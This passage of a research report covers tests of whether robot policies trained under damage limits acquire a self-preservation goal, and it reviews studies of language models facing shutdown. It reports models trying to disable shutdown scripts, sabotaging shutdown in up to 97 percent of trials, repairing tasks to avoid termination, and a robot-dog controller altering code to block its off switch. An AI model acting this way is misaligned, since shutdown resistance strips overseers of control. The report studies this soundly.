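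The third test removes the instrumental reason for self-protection. Suppose the steps carry a 2 percent risk of a fall that ends the day's work, with 20 deliveries worth 6 points each still to come. That risk reduces the expected reward by 2.4 points, so the ramp is now better for the task. If the tester swaps in an identical robot after each fall and the deliveries continue, a fall loses only the current delivery, and the risk reduces the expected reward by only 0.12 points. A policy that was protecting future reward should then return to the steps, provided it has learned about the replacement or receives a signal that one is waiting.

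Removing the threat of an early end can also stop reckless behaviour. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average reward. In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left. Raising its budget from 10 points to 100 would make it bear the full loss from a bad answer, so it would then prefer the moderate answer to the very detailed one.

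For the sacrifice test, the operator could authorise the robot to jump off a ledge to finish an urgent delivery, knowing that the landing will snap a cheap pin built to break. The run ends with the delivery, so the broken pin cannot reduce any later reward. The operator also has to suspend the damage limit and stop any safety filter from blocking the jump. The authorisation must reach the policy as an input that was used in training. The tester should use a kind of damage that training did not include, because if training rewarded exactly this jump, the test would show only that the robot had learned it.

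### Results with more than one explanation

A robot that stays cautious after a limit is loosened may only be repeating a habit from training, such as walking around puddles. A new hazard, such as loose gravel, can help distinguish a habit from a goal. If the robot has a general goal of staying intact and can recognise the danger, it should avoid the gravel, which a habit tied to puddles shouldn't make it do. The test is imperfect, because the habit could carry over if gravel and puddles produce similar sensor readings.

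Indifference to protection is also ambiguous. The robot may take the steps because it never learned that the ramp spares its knees. The tester can check this by setting a tight damage limit, if the policy has an input for one. If the robot then switches to the ramp, it has learned the difference. Likewise, a robot that doesn't make the authorised jump may be unable to, so the tester should first check that it can make the same jump with a pin that won't break.

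The training method also affects what counts as surplus. A logarithmic barrier rewards some distance from the limit, so a robot trained with one should give up a little task performance for extra safety even if it has learned nothing more general. The strongest evidence for a self-preservation objective would be a policy that gives up more performance for protection than its training can explain, keeps doing so when damage has no consequences and when hazards are unfamiliar, and does not make an authorised sacrifice that it is able to make.

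### Pressing the off switch

A switch-off test measures whether a robot resists shutdown, which is a separate question from whether it avoids damage. A torque limit gives a robot no reason to resist, so a robot that does is most likely resisting because it still has reward to earn from its task. A robot could also pass because its learning algorithm ignores interruptions, and in Langlois and Everitt's gridworlds such algorithms also ignored self-damage. A tester can separate these causes by pressing the switch both during a task and after it, when the robot has no reward left to earn.

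Google DeepMind's 2025 study of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro included this comparison. The model solved maths problems and used a command to request each new one. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that next request immediately. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

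| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

When the model did not comply, it often tried to save its results or submit them early, and sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script. Its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

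A commenter on the study objected that the model may still recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its goals but give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained without a general tendency towards self-preservation, because it was enough that the model was trying to finish this particular task. The perfect score after the task was finished supports the researcher's view, but this test can't detect a weak preference that instructions easily override.

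Other language models have been harder to stop. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general problem because it comes from a single kind of task and most of the models showed little sign of resistance.

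The study's experimental design is good, but it provides almost no evidence about a walking robot trained under a damage constraint. Gemini takes instructions in words and had no body to damage in this test, while the robot may have no input through which anyone could tell it that shutdown has priority.

### What researchers have tried

The closest experiment to a sacrifice test also used language models. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed the instruction, while some other models abandoned the task. However, a model that refused could have inferred that its user would not want to lose the agent, because an order to fetch treasure does not clearly authorise a sacrifice.

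*SysAdmin* (2026) comes closer to the third test because it compares runs with and without a threat. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 faced termination if its pass rate fell below 70 percent. It went back to repair failed tasks much more often in those runs, and openly stated that it did so to avoid termination. But repairing failed tasks is also useful work, so the model did not have to give up anything for its own survival.

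*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies of self-preservation in language models and finds only weak evidence. Both studies used such conspicuous threats that the results could reflect either instrumental self-preservation or a reaction to how the researchers set up the scenario.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the only relevant test on a physical robot found for this report. A language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room containing a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, for example by changing the robot's code. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent, so the two results are compatible. In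 simulation, instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. The test examined how the model responded to an interrupted patrol and did not involve damage to the robot.

No known test from 2025 or 2026 compares the self-protective behaviour of constraint-trained and penalty-trained policies on a physical robot. An engineer could start in simulation by training several policies under a limit, noting where the multiplier settles, and training the same number of policies with a fixed penalty of that weight. The engineer would then run the four tests on every policy. The comparison needs many policies of each kind because a goal that appears in one training run may not appear in the next, and repeated trials of a single policy can't show how often training produces that goal.
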